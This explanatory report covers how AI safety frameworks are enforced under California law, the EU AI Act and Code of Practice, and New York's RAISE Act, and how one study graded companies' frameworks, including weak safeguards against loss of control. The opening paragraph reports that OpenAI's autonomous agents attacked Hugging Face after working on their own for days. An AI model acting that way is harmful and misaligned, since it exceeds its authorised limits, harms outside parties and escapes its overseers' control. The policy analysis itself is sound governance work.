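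The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The dispute came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reported no ruling or penalty.

By then OpenAI's defence was harder to repeat. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI was already treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. Both conditions in OpenAI's own reading therefore seemed to be met, at least for large-scale internal use, though an evaluation might not count as that kind of deployment. Calvin and Johnston also thought that at least one of the models had reached Critical,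 although Johnston conceded that the definition's phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after a review.

The legal position had also changed. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, and the disputed requirement isn't in it. In February, Nolan described the Midas Project's claim as concerning commitments that California law had made binding, but in July Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project could make the same complaint about its conduct but would need a different legal argument.

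### The EU and New York

The EU's Code of Practice says more about training than SB 53 does. Its safety chapter includes the promise, which xAI borrowed, to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable. It also calls for suitable safeguards throughout a model's life, such as filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, and for lighter evaluations at points during development that the developer sets. But like most of the companies' own frameworks, the chapter leaves the choice of training method to the developer.

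Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, but Meta is still bound by the EU AI Act and must show in some other way that it is managing systemic risks.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. None of these powers expressly allows the Commission to stop a training run, but a developer that expects to lose the European market has a strong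 reason to stop one itself.

The Commission can also see more than the public can. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework that it maintains under the Code. The full version might contain stricter provisions on training. If it does, the Commission could hold OpenAI to them, but researchers and journalists could not tell whether the company had complied.

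New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties, which adds a second enforcer in the United States, but enforcement will still depend on what the developer has written in its framework.

### How one study graded the frameworks

Researchers can compare a developer's promises with those of its competitors, though they can't fine it. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' frameworks using 65 weighted criteria they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups and another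 scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

The median company scored only 18% overall, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would score 51%. This suggests that the companies could do considerably better without inventing anything new, though even 51% is well below what the researchers expect from a mature industry.

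Among the criteria for treating risks, safeguards against loss of control scored lowest. The researchers call these safeguards "assurance processes", meaning ways of showing that a model won't cause harm even if it has the ability to. The median score was 6%. OpenAI did best with 30%, no other company got more than 22%, and nine of the twelve got 10% or less. The best scores were 74% for securing models and 40% for preventing misuse. The researchers suggest that security scored higher than misuse prevention because companies can borrow established cybersecurity protocols, while misuse safeguards have no equivalent precedent.

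The loss-of-control score combined marks for three questions. The first was whether the company had a plan for developing such safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each got 25% for saying they intended to work on them. The second was whether the company could show that the safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI got 50% for its list of claims about why a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, although the researchers saw these more as goals than as measurable standards. The third was whether the company had stated the assumptions behind its safeguards. Google DeepMind got 50% for recognising that it relies on assumptions about a model's tendencies, though it didn't spell them out.

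The study also graded each company's policy for halting development if its safeguards fell short.

| Developer | Version graded | Overall | Governance | Halt policy | Replaced since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | 34% | 49% | 50% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | 33% | 35% | 50% | No |
| Meta | 2025 | 21% | 15% | 50% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | 20% | 11% | 25% or less | Yes |
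| xAI | August 2025 | 16% | 16% | 50% | Yes |

Four companies shared the highest score for halting, and three have since changed the provisions that earned it. Anthropic removed its unconditional pause, Meta changed both its trigger and its condition for continuing, and xAI replaced its framework. Only OpenAI's halt rule is unchanged since the researchers graded it, and OpenAI has announced that it will revise the rule.

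xAI's score for halting looks too generous. The researchers say that they mark down words like "may", and the passage they quote from xAI says that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Shutting down a system that people are using also does little about a model that is still in training. Meta's 50% is more defensible because its promise to stop was firm, although the researchers noted the weakness of its "uniquely enable" test.

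The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They graded what companies had written, so a careful company with a thin document could score worse than a careless one with a detailed document. They also checked whether a process existed, but not whether it was any good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, so the ranking calls for some caution. The top scores are also close enough that another team could reasonably have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

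The comparison of successive versions is harder to dispute because anyone can check it against the texts. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will" update a safety case as its tests and its understanding of threats develop. In version 3.0, it wrote that it "may" do so if monitoring after release shows a need. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but by August it said that it might give them unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. SB 53 now requires a developer to justify any material change to the document it has designated under the law, but not changes to other documents.
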